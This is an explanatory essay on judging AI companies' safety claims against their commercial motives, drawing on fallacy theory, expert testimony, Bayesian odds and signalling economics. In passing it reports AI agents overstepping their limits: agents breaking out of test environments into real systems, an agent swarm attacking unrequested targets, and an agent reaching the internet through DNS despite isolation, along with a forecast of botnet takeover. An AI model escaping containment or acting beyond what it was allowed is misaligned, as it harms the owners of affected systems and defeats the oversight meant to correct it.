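# Can AI safety claims be judged apart from an AI company's commercial motives?

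## What the dispute is about

Some of the best-known warnings about artificial intelligence come from the companies that build it. These companies also sell AI systems, raise money from investors to build more powerful ones and pay their staff partly in shares, so they stand to gain or lose from what customers, investors and governments believe about the danger. The dispute is about whether their safety claims can be judged apart from this financial interest. It became public in the autumn of 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI described their own technology as a danger to the world while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

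### June to November 2026

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the rival Claude models. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. OpenAI filed within the same two weeks. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that during this period both companies also published papers warning that AI was advancing faster than regulation could follow, and released their most powerful models to date. Later that summer the two companies disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission.

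On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the two firms were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Evan Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), but replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

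The following weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. On 23 September Altman told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

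Four days later, the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain. Its report, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), which ABC News carried, suggested political goals ahead of the American midterm elections and the money that the companies and their investors stood to make from listing on an unsettled stock market. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that the company had just paused training of its most advanced models. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" meant to help China.

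In the prospectus it made public on 26 October, Anthropic told potential shareholders that AI might endanger humanity. The company sold its shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reported that this was the largest IPO in history. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, opening at $111.50 and closing at $97.17. That morning Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised its "safety-first" culture from the Nasdaq stage in New York. More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, stood outside the company's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones.

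The timing is consistent with two explanations. One is that companies with shares to sell found it useful to describe their product as powerful enough to end the world. The other is that the people closest to the models were frightened when the models escaped their test environments in the summer, and the share sales happened to fall in the same months because the companies had started the paperwork in June. People at Anthropic had also been issuing such warnings for years before the company had any shares to sell to the public, although it was raising private money for much of that time.

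### Why these companies need so much money

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the usual examples. Training a model means running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. This takes huge numbers of specialised chips working for weeks or months, and answering customers' requests takes more. A developer has to reserve chips, buildings and electricity well before it knows what the finished model will earn, and it can then quickly lose its customers to a rival with a better model.

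Anthropic's finances give an idea of how much money is involved. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), citing the prospectus, reports revenue of $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, and a loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The loss is mostly not the reason for raising money, since much of it came from a one-off charge. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes some $80 billion of losses to accounting, because the company had to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares as it became more valuable. By his reading, more cash came in than went out in the first half of the year.

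Anthropic's future costs are larger. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, and expects the company to need more. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of sales at that rate. A company in this position has to grow very fast, or keep persuading investors that it will.

A commercial motive is a gain in revenue, investment, share value or competitive position that a speaker could expect from being believed, whether or not the speaker is right. A sincere speaker can have one. A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, could distort a judgement that others rely on, even if it does not. Saying that Amodei has a conflict of interest when he describes the dangers of AI describes his situation and does not accuse him of lying or of being wrong.

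Money could affect what a frontier developer says through at least six channels, and they do not all run in the same direction.

The most obvious commercial motive is revenue. Sceptics described in the Associated Press's coverage see talk of threats to humanity as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. But such talk can also alarm customers or a government. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of citizens or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company has told investors the resulting fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

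Fundraising rewards a large story about the future, since investors are paying for earnings that do not exist yet. Once a company has listed, its share price turns that story into a number every trading day. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, put Anthropic's market value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day and noted that it had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. (Newsweek gave $1.27 trillion for the first day's close, which is hard to square with the peak of over $2 trillion in the same article.)

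Because Anthropic's staff hold equity, its share price affects the personal finances of the people who do the research. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held around 1.8 billion share options, which let them buy at an average of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. Together these were worth more than $270 billion at the close of the first day of trading. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the staff's combined paper wealth by about $2.9 billion. A safety researcher's judgment that a model is not fit to release can have a small effect on the value of her own savings.

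Competition matters because a claim about danger is often also a claim about rivals, or an argument for a rule that rivals would have to obey. Legal liability differs from the other motives because it gives a company reasons both to disclose dangers and to avoid mentioning them. Shareholders can sue a company that left a known risk out of its prospectus, so the company has a reason to list every danger there, however remote. But if someone sues the same company over harm its model caused, it would much prefer never to have called the model dangerous.

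### Four kinds of claim

A risk claim is any statement about how dangerous or safe an AI system is or will be. The claims made in autumn 2026 were of four kinds, and a commercial motive matters in a different way for each.

A warning is a risk claim that the danger is large. Amodei (2026) gave one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Citing this incident, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

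A warning like this may make a company money by persuading buyers that its product is powerful, or lose it money by persuading legislators to restrict the product, and the outcome is hard to predict. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, written the week Coxon resigned, described the companies as panicking that the public already disliked AI and that both parties might rush to slow it down. Which danger a company warns about can matter as much as how large the danger is. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that exist today, such as the use of AI in weapons. A company might benefit from warning about a distant catastrophe even if a warning about last month's hacking incident would hurt it.

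The direction of the commercial motive is much clearer for a reassurance, the claim that a model or practice is safe enough. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois offered a mild one in September, telling the Associated Press that people want to know AI is being developed safely and that this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Such statements help a company release its next model on time, keep its customers and hold off a regulator. A reassurance can hurt the company later if something goes wrong and people remember it, but it nearly always helps on the day the company gives it. So it is a little strange that most of the suspicion in autumn 2026 fell on warnings, where the direction of the motive is hardest to determine.

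A policy proposal is a claim about what law or rule the danger calls for. In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, then common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. In November he added principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Whether a rule serves a company's commercial interest depends on which companies it slows. A rule that slows only one company hurts that company, while a rule that slows every company equally keeps the leader ahead. Anthropic has committed to acting alone only on the evaluators. Amodei is open about the attraction of the other steps, writing that coordinated pacing would provide time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial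 advantage".

A claim of fitness is a company's claim that it is better placed than others to build the technology. Examples are Daniela Amodei's speech at the Nasdaq and Anthropic's stated aim of a "race to the top", in which it pushes competitors to be careful by proving that a careful developer can succeed commercially. But Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. A claim of fitness is close to an advertisement, so the motive for making it is obvious. It is less obvious that the claim's value depends on the warning that the technology is dangerous, because being the most careful maker of a product is worth little if people think the product is harmless.

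These kinds of claim usually appear together. Amodei's September essay contains a warning, a policy proposal and a claim of fitness within a few pages. Whether to believe the essay is therefore three separate questions, since a reader could accept that swarms of agents are dangerous, doubt that embedded evaluators would do much about the danger, and reject the idea that Anthropic should be building such systems.

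### Three senses of "separate"

"Separate" is also ambiguous. People who say that safety claims can or cannot be separated from commercial motives may mean logical, evidential or institutional separation.

The logical question is whether a motive has any bearing on whether a claim is true. In the botnet example, agents either will or won't be able to seize the internet within a year, and Anthropic had shares to sell in either case. People who dismiss the warnings as a sales pitch talk as though Anthropic's interest in selling shares were evidence about what agents will be able to do. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has called the appeals for a slowdown fearmongering from a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which is a remark about the people making the appeals.

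The evidential question is how much a company's word should count. It would hardly arise if outsiders could check everything for themselves. But the large developers work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios observed, and have early data on future models months ahead. For some of what they describe, outsiders have little besides the developers' testimony. Listeners have to decide how far to discount that testimony because the speaker could profit, and whether to give it more weight when the speaker seems to lose by it. Coxon insisted that his fears were no "marketing stunt", and he left two months before his equity vested, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Someone could decide either way whether that makes him a better witness without taking any view on how the botnet forecast will turn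 out.

Part of the dispute is whether a court, a regulator or the public can judge an AI company's safety claims separately from its commercial motives. Institutions sometimes try to keep the two questions separate. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, makes companies disclose their risks but does not itself rule on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains the prospectus, carries the usual notice that the commission has not judged whether the contents are accurate. Elsewhere the two questions seem to be tied together on purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, so the same people have to weigh the money and the danger in a single decision.

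A person can give different answers to these questions without contradicting himself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks of AI worse, and grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine. He still thinks Amodei should not set the pace, because Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. This objection would hold even if the warning were entirely true. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to address part of this worry by letting people outside the company confirm that it is keeping its promises. For now, though, Anthropic gives that access voluntarily, and no law requires it to continue.

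## Does a motive bear on whether a claim is true?

Logicians have named several errors people make when they judge whether a claim is true by who is making it. Four of them come up in the dispute about AI companies, and people often confuse them because they overlap.

The broadest of these fallacies is the genetic fallacy, which the textbook publisher McGraw Hill defines in a glossary as rejecting a claim because of its origin or history. People can commit it even when nobody involved has anything to gain. An example is dismissing the idea that AI could escape human control because science fiction writers had it first, since what novelists imagined decades ago has no effect on what software can do now.

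An ad hominem argument uses something about a speaker to assess what the speaker claims, and the circumstantial version uses the speaker's situation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, Hans Hansen gives the example of industrialists who produce studies showing that their factories' pollution is within the law. People may reject the studies as self-serving, but the studies may still be sound. A situation can also create a bias that has little to do with money. Evan Hubinger, who sided with Coxon in September, leads alignment science at Anthropic. Dismissing his opinion because people in that line of work always fear the worst would be a circumstantial ad hominem.

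An appeal to motive, which is narrower still, rejects a claim because the person making it would gain if others believed it. An example is "Amodei's warning about a botnet is false, because Anthropic had shares to sell." People who argue this way usually show only that a motive could exist, not that it affected what the speaker said. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeremy Bentham's 1824 catalogue of fallacies in parliamentary debate included accusations of bad motives among the tricks that draw attention "from the measure to the man".

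An appeal to motive offers the motive as a reason to think a claim false, whereas "Bulverism" assumes the claim is false and uses the motive to explain why someone made it. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and critic, invented the word in the 1940s. His imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, aged five, hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and the boy concludes that he will never need to refute anybody again. President Trump's "HOAX" remark was Bulverism, unless he also had an argument about the risks themselves. AI enthusiasts do the same when they dismiss a sceptical professor's doubts by saying she cannot bear to see a machine do her job.

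Lewis compared the problem to checking a man's belief that he has a large bank balance. Speculating about his wishes will never show whether he is right. Somebody has to do the sum, and it is worth asking what misled him only if the sum shows he is wrong.

### From the motive to the conclusion

Suppose a company announces that its newest model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Call this claim X. A sceptic replies:

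1. The company says X.
2. The company will make money if people believe X.
3. So X is false.

Some sceptics prefer a milder ending: so nobody needs to consider X.

Both premises could be true of a model that really does break into networks. To conclude that X is false, the sceptic must also assume that companies make money only from false beliefs, and nobody thinks that. For example, the maker of an effective antibiotic profits when doctors believe it works.

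A weaker premise is much easier to defend, namely that a company that would profit from X is more likely than a disinterested speaker to say X even if X is false. If so, the company's statement is weaker evidence for X than the same statement from someone with nothing to gain. How much weaker depends on probabilities that can't be worked out from the motive alone. In the extreme case, where the company would have said X whether or not it was true, its statement gives a listener no reason to believe either X or its opposite.

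The milder conclusion fails for another reason. Even if the company's word were no evidence for X, there might be other evidence, and someone would have to look at it to know. A reader with limited time may sensibly read somebody else's work instead, but that is a decision about how to use her time, and it leaves her with no opinion on X.

*It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) illustrates how wholesale dismissal can be used against a speaker whichever side she takes. Wilma, a director of an American coal company, argues that reports on acid rain greatly exaggerate the problem. Bob responds by pointing out her job. Krabbe and Walton think this is a fair point, particularly if Wilma had kept quiet about it. But if she had argued that acid rain was a serious problem, Bob could have called her a hypocrite for working in an industry that helps cause it. They call this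 the Houtlosser Dilemma, after Peter Houtlosser, who raised it at a summer school in 1991.

Critics can cite motive to dismiss whatever the head of an AI company says about safety. When Amodei says that AI is dangerous, they can answer that he is advertising its power, or ask why he builds it. If he said it was safe, they could answer that he has a commercial interest in saying so. Since AI is either dangerous or it isn't, anyone who rejects both statements on these grounds is certain to reject a true one.

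Krabbe and Walton propose that the accusation should shift the burden of proof but not end the discussion. Wilma might concede that people would expect a coal director to play down acid rain, then point to an independent agency that investigated and reached the same result, and Bob would have to consider that evidence.

Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, lists questions for testing the closely related charge that a speaker does not practise what she preaches. Walton and Krabbe prefer to reserve the word "circumstantial" for this charge and call accusations of self-interest the "bias type". In one of Walton's cases, a parent who smokes tells her child not to. The child has reason to doubt her sincerity, but he would be mistaken to conclude that smoking is harmless, because the parent may be able to show him evidence of diseased lungs. Two of Walton's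 questions apply equally well to financial motives. The first is whether the speaker's argument depends on her credibility. The second is whether the critic is concluding that her credibility is open to question or that what she says is false.

Perhaps hardly anyone draws the stronger conclusion. Hitchcock takes this view in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, after looking for real examples and deciding that the textbooks were unfair to them. One example came from a 2005 public talk on climate change. The speaker, a government cloud physicist, showed a slide stating that people with much to lose if policies changed were backing nearly all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock wrote to him afterwards, suggesting that such remarks are usually meant as a warning to scrutinise an opponent's argument very carefully. The physicist replied that this was exactly his point.

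Hitchcock accepts that treating bias as proof of error would be a mistake, though he doubts that people make it. He reads talk of bias as a warning to scrutinise a claim, and much of the suspicion of AI companies fits that reading. But such a warning is only useful if someone then examines the claim, and people who call a claim a "hoax" don't seem to be asking for that.

### Arguments and testimony

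Walton's question about credibility decides most cases. If a company gives an argument whose premises anyone can check, the argument doesn't depend on the company's honesty, so its motive doesn't matter. But if the company reports something that only its staff have seen, their honesty and care are part of the evidence. Krabbe and Walton therefore think personal attacks are most often legitimate where hard evidence is lacking and people have to rely on witnesses or authorities.

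The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver may reasonably believe what he hears until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The blindfold removes his reason to trust the speaker, but once he is watching the traffic himself, it no longer affects what he should believe about the cars.

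Readers can check a mathematical proof that a company publishes in full, whatever the company's motive. Even if the chief executive ordered the work purely to impress investors, each line either follows from the lines before it or doesn't. An experiment can be checked almost as independently of the company if it releases everything others need to run the experiment again. But motive can still affect which experiments the company publishes. Others could successfully repeat a published test ten times without learning whether the company had left nine other tests with worse results unpublished.

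A company's report on an unreleased model is mostly testimony. Outsiders cannot run the model, so they have to take the staff's word for what it did, how often the staff tried to make it misbehave and what the report leaves out. Outsiders can still judge the reasoning. If the staff looked for sabotage in one setting, found none and declared the model safe everywhere, a reader can accept their whole description of the test and see that the conclusion goes beyond it. Some events also have witnesses outside the company. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into real computer systems in the summer of 2026, the people who ran those systems were able to keep their own records.

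Forecasts by chief executives mix argument, testimony and judgement. Amodei's botnet forecast starts from an incident that people outside his company know about, and to that extent it is an argument. He may also be drawing on what he has seen of unreleased models, which would be testimony. The rest is his judgement of how fast the technology will improve. A commercial motive can influence this part most, because so little constrains it. The motive might lead him to find some trends more convincing than others, without his misreporting anything.

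Waiting is only a limited test of his forecast. The 6 to 12 months he gave run from March to September 2027, but he wrote about what a swarm could do. If no swarm has done it by then, that would not prove that none could have.

### One report, two signatures

Suppose there are two identical copies of a report that describes 200 tests of an unreleased model and concludes that the model is safe to release. The company that wants to sell the model has signed one copy. A university with no stake in the model has signed the other, and its researchers had the same access as the company's staff.

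A reader may reasonably trust the company's copy less than the professor's. She may suspect that the company stopped testing when the results looked good, ask it for the raw records sooner, and wait for confirmation before relying on its conclusion. But she should judge anything she can check on the page the same way in both copies. If 200 tests are too few to catch a rare failure, they are too few in both, and a weak inference is no stronger when a professor makes it. The signature also has no effect on how the model behaves after release.

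One way to sort objections to the company's report is to ask whether each would also apply to the university's copy. "Two hundred tests are too few" applies equally to both, so it concerns the argument. "They probably left out the failures" is much weaker against the university, because it concerns how far to trust whoever reported the results. "They just want to sell it" doesn't apply to the university, and a critic who raises only this objection has not yet said anything about the tests.

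In practice, the university would seldom have the same access. An academic with no stake in the company who has used a model for an afternoon may well be a worse witness to what it does than an engineer who owns shares but has worked on the model for months. Motive is one of several facts that bear on a witness's reliability. Goldman's blindfolded man was unreliable because he couldn't see, even though he had no motive to mislead anyone.

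### Readers who cannot check

The discussion so far applies to readers who can follow a company's argument. Few people can check a proof in advanced mathematics or say how many tests are enough to catch a rare failure. Everyone else can only treat a published argument as an expert's word. If that is right, nearly everything an AI company publishes is testimony to nearly everyone who hears of it, and the company's motive almost always matters in deciding whether to believe it.

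Goldman's paper is about people in this position, who must choose between disagreeing experts without becoming experts themselves. He calls a statement esoteric if a layperson can't judge whether it is true, and he accepts that such statements make up a large part of any expert's argument. A layperson therefore has trouble becoming justified in believing a conclusion directly, by seeing that the premises are true and support it. She may manage it indirectly, by watching how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, that is some sign of who knows more. Goldman admits that this sign is delicate, because quick and polished answers may reflect only practice. A large company can pay for its experts to practice extensively.

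The five kinds of evidence on his list are the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including formal credentials), evidence of the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion gets no further evidence for it from learning that a thousand followers share it. Another person's agreement adds support only if she is more likely to agree with the guru when he is right than when he is wrong. Many of Anthropic's employees presumably joined because they already shared the founders' view of the danger. Their agreement with Amodei adds some support where they have run their own experiments or looked hard for flaws in his reasoning, but very little where they adopted the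 view from him.

Goldman argues that if a layperson has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the rival is, and no other basis for choosing, she is justified in placing greater trust in the rival. He cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not show that any particular company-sponsored study was wrong, and companies may have invested in drugs that already looked promising. But a patient who can't read the studies and knows only who paid for them has a reason to be more careful with the company-sponsored ones.

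The rule only lets her compare speakers. She can trust the rival more, but she can't infer that the biased expert's claim is false. The rule also doesn't help when both experts have something to gain. Goldman says this is often the case, and it is common among the people arguing about AI.

Goldman notes that information about interests is some of the easiest for a layperson to get. Anyone can find out that Anthropic sold shares in November, while judging its research takes years of training. People can therefore easily give the motive more weight than it deserves. Goldman suspects that track records are better evidence. He gives the example that in 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right has shown her ability to people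 who could not have made them. Similarly, when a company releases a model it has already described, outsiders can repeat some of the tests and let everyone else know whether the description was accurate.

Most people do take technical arguments on trust, as the objection says, but they don't always have to trust the company. If a company publishes a proof, a layperson can rely on outside mathematicians to check it, and on competitors who would be glad to find a mistake. But if the company describes a model that nobody else has used, she has only the company's word. She can't check the proof or the model herself, but she can find out, usually without any mathematics, whether people with no stake in the answer were able to check and whether any of them did.

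## How much an interested party's word is worth

When nobody outside a company has used its model, a reader has to decide how far the company's word should change her mind. Probability theory has a rule for this, named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.20 gives odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

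odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. When the evidence is a company's statement, the company's motives affect both probabilities.

### One warning, three companies

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into well-defended networks without human help, and the developer then warns that it can. The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with others.

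A developer with nothing to gain or lose would warn with probability 0.8 if the model had the ability and 0.1 if it did not, since testers sometimes miss an ability and sometimes report one the model lacks. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8. Multiplying the reader's odds of 0.25 by 8 gives odds of 2, which is a probability of 0.67.

A developer that gains from alarm, perhaps because frightening products impress investors, warns more freely. If it would warn about a dangerous model with probability 0.9 and a harmless one with probability 0.6, a warning is only 1.5 times as likely when the model is dangerous. A reader who put the probability of danger at 0.20 before the warning would raise it to 0.27.

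A developer that would be harmed by public alarm, perhaps because it fears a ban, keeps quiet whenever it can. It would warn with probability 0.3 if its model were dangerous and 0.01 if it were harmless. A warning is therefore 30 times as likely from a developer with a dangerous model, and after hearing one, the reader should put the probability of danger at 0.88.

| Developer | Warns if the ability is there | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Reader's probability after a warning | After silence |
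|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Loses by alarm | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.88 | 0.15 |

Silence, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from a company that gains from alarm. Such a company rarely stays quiet about a real danger, so its silence lowers the reader's estimate to 0.06, almost as low as a disinterested developer's silence would. The silence of a company that loses by alarm lowers the estimate only to 0.15, because that company would probably have said nothing whether or not the danger was real.

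A motive to alarm pulls the likelihood ratio towards 1. At 1, the warning provides no evidence either way, and the reader's estimate stays at 0.20. The motive alone does not pull the ratio below 1, which would make the warning evidence of safety. That would require the company to be more likely to warn about a harmless model than about a dangerous one. Someone could argue that this happens because companies with weak products exaggerate the danger while companies with dangerous ones keep quiet for fear of regulators. But that claim needs evidence about how companies behave, beyond the fact that the company has shares to sell.

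Both interested developers in the example have a conflict of interest, possibly an equally large one, but one company's warning has a likelihood ratio twenty times the other's. A reader therefore learns very little from knowing that a speaker has a motive until she also knows whether that motive favors the claim.

Often she doesn't know whether the company gains or loses from alarm. If she thinks the two equally likely, the probability that its warning is true is 0.33, well below 0.58, the midpoint between 0.27 and 0.88. This is because companies that gain from alarm warn more often, so a warning makes it more likely that the company is one of them. If each sort of company has 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, those that gain from alarm issue 660 warnings, of which 180 are true, and those that lose from it issue 68, of which 60 are true. In total, 240 of the 728 warnings are true, or 33%.

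Two readers can therefore agree about the technology and still disagree about a warning. If one is 90% sure that alarm hurts the company commercially, the warning raises her probability that it is true from 0.20 to 0.57. If the other is 90% sure that alarm helps the company, his rises only to 0.28. Much of the argument over Amodei's essays follows this pattern. People who call them marketing assume that fear helps sell the product, while people who find them alarming tend to assume that no sensible company would invite legislators to restrict its main product just before selling shares. Reminding either side that Anthropic has a commercial interest would not change its mind, because both have already taken that interest into account and disagree about whether alarm serves it.

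Goldman's point about the guru's followers applies to warnings too. Suppose three companies that gain from alarm each tested their own models for a danger common to all of them and independently decided whether to speak. If all three gave warnings, the reader could multiply her odds by 1.5 three times and reach a probability of 0.46. But if the second and third spoke up because the first had, and would have done so whatever their tests showed, she should stay at 0.27, the probability after one warning. Altman and Musk's support for Amodei's call for a slowdown could fit either case.

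Nobody knows the probabilities for any real company, so the exact figures deserve little trust. But a reader should still ask how likely the company would have been to make the same claim if it were false. People who discuss motives usually ask only why the company might have made it.

### Admissions that cost the speaker something

Lawyers have long relied on the reasoning behind the 0.88. American courts generally exclude hearsay, second-hand reports of what somebody said outside court. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for a "statement against interest" when the speaker cannot testify and the statement was so damaging to her money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it.

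In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court narrowed the exception. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted that he was transporting it and said it belonged to a man called Williamson. The admission was plainly against his interest, but blaming somebody more important might have got him a lighter sentence. The Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker, because those parts do not make the rest more credible.

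Company documents about safety mix admissions and self-praise in similar ways. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent training on a search task got a message out to a public chatbot, although its environment should have kept it off the internet. It used the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of OpenAI's later account, reports that monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours.

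The 15 minutes reflect well on OpenAI, but the two and a half hours do not. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that staff handling the most serious alerts were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Unless this alert was classed as less serious, staff exceeded that limit by about two hours. A reader can accept the unfavourable admission fairly readily, but by the Court's reasoning it should not make her more confident in the company's assurance that it has since closed the gap.

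It can be hard to tell whether a statement goes against a company's interest, because the same statement can hurt the company with one audience and help it with another. "Our agents broke out of their test environment" damages a company that wants customers to feel safe, but investors might hear it as a boast about how capable the agents are. "We left a gap in our network restrictions and were slow to stop the run" is much harder to hear as a boast. An admission is most useful when it would hurt the speaker whatever the speaker plausibly wants.

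### What talk alone can convey

In the example, each company's probabilities of warning were given. Economists have also studied what happens when the speaker chooses her words strategically and the listener knows it. The classic treatment, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), concerns what economists now call cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that the listener cannot check.

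In their leading example, put in terms of AI, a model's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and a regulator thinks every level equally likely before hearing anything. She wants to set restrictions at exactly the level of danger. The company knows the level but wants restrictions 0.1 higher, perhaps because they would hurt its rivals more.

If the regulator believed whatever number the company gave her, a company that saw a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6. She could learn to subtract 0.1, but the company would then add 0.2, and so on. Exact reports therefore can't remain credible.

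A vague claim can be credible even when the company wants restrictions somewhat stricter than the danger warrants. Suppose danger and restrictions are both measured from 0 to 1, and the company wants restrictions 0.1 above the danger. It says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The regulator sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A company that sees danger of exactly 0.3 wants restrictions of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching words. A company that sees less danger prefers the result of saying "low", and one that sees more prefers the result of saying "high". Neither side has a reason to change its behavior, and the regulator learns which range the danger is in.

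How much she learns depends on how far the company's interests are from hers. If the company wanted restrictions only 0.05 too high, it could still send three distinct, informative messages, with boundaries between them at about 0.13 and 0.47. If it wanted them 0.25 too high or more, she would learn nothing from what it said.

In the version with two messages, "low" covers a range of 0.3 and "high" covers a range of 0.7, so a company that wants more alarm is more informative when it says the danger is low. The reverse would be true of a company that wanted laxer rules, because its "high" would cover the narrower range. Crawford and Sobel's result is close to the legal rule about statements against interest, although their speaker is never forced to admit anything.

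The model is also a reason to be wary of precise figures. If a listener thinks Amodei wants stricter rules than she does, she can take his estimate of the damage from a botnet to mean that the damage would be high, but she probably shouldn't rely on the exact figure.

Blanket cynicism is also stable. If the regulator ignores everything the company says, the company has no reason to make its statements match the danger, so she is right to ignore them. In the example, this leaves both worse off. Averaged over all the levels of danger it might find, the company would do better if it could commit in advance to telling the truth. So a company may want outside inspectors for selfish reasons, because without some check it gains little even from honest statements. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is consistent with both that motive and a sincere one.

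### Facts that others can check

The regulator learns much more if the company can show her proof. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study sellers who can withhold what they know but cannot get away with lying about it.

Suppose an outside laboratory puts a company's model through ten containment tests and gives the company a certificate of how many it passed. The company wants to look safe, and it can publish or withhold the certificate but cannot forge one. A company with ten passes will publish. Readers then know that a company with an unpublished certificate passed nine at most, so a company with nine passes does better to publish than to be grouped with companies that passed fewer. The same reasoning then applies to a company with eight passes, and so on down.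 Every company therefore publishes except perhaps one that passed none, so readers are right to assume that a company that withholds its certificate passed none.

This silence is different from the silence in the table. A company that would be hurt by alarm says little about its model's dangers whether or not they are real, so a missing warning is only weak evidence that the model is safe. A missing certificate is strong evidence that the company had no good one to publish, because publishing it would have helped the company and had no drawback. Reassurances without results therefore deserve particular suspicion.

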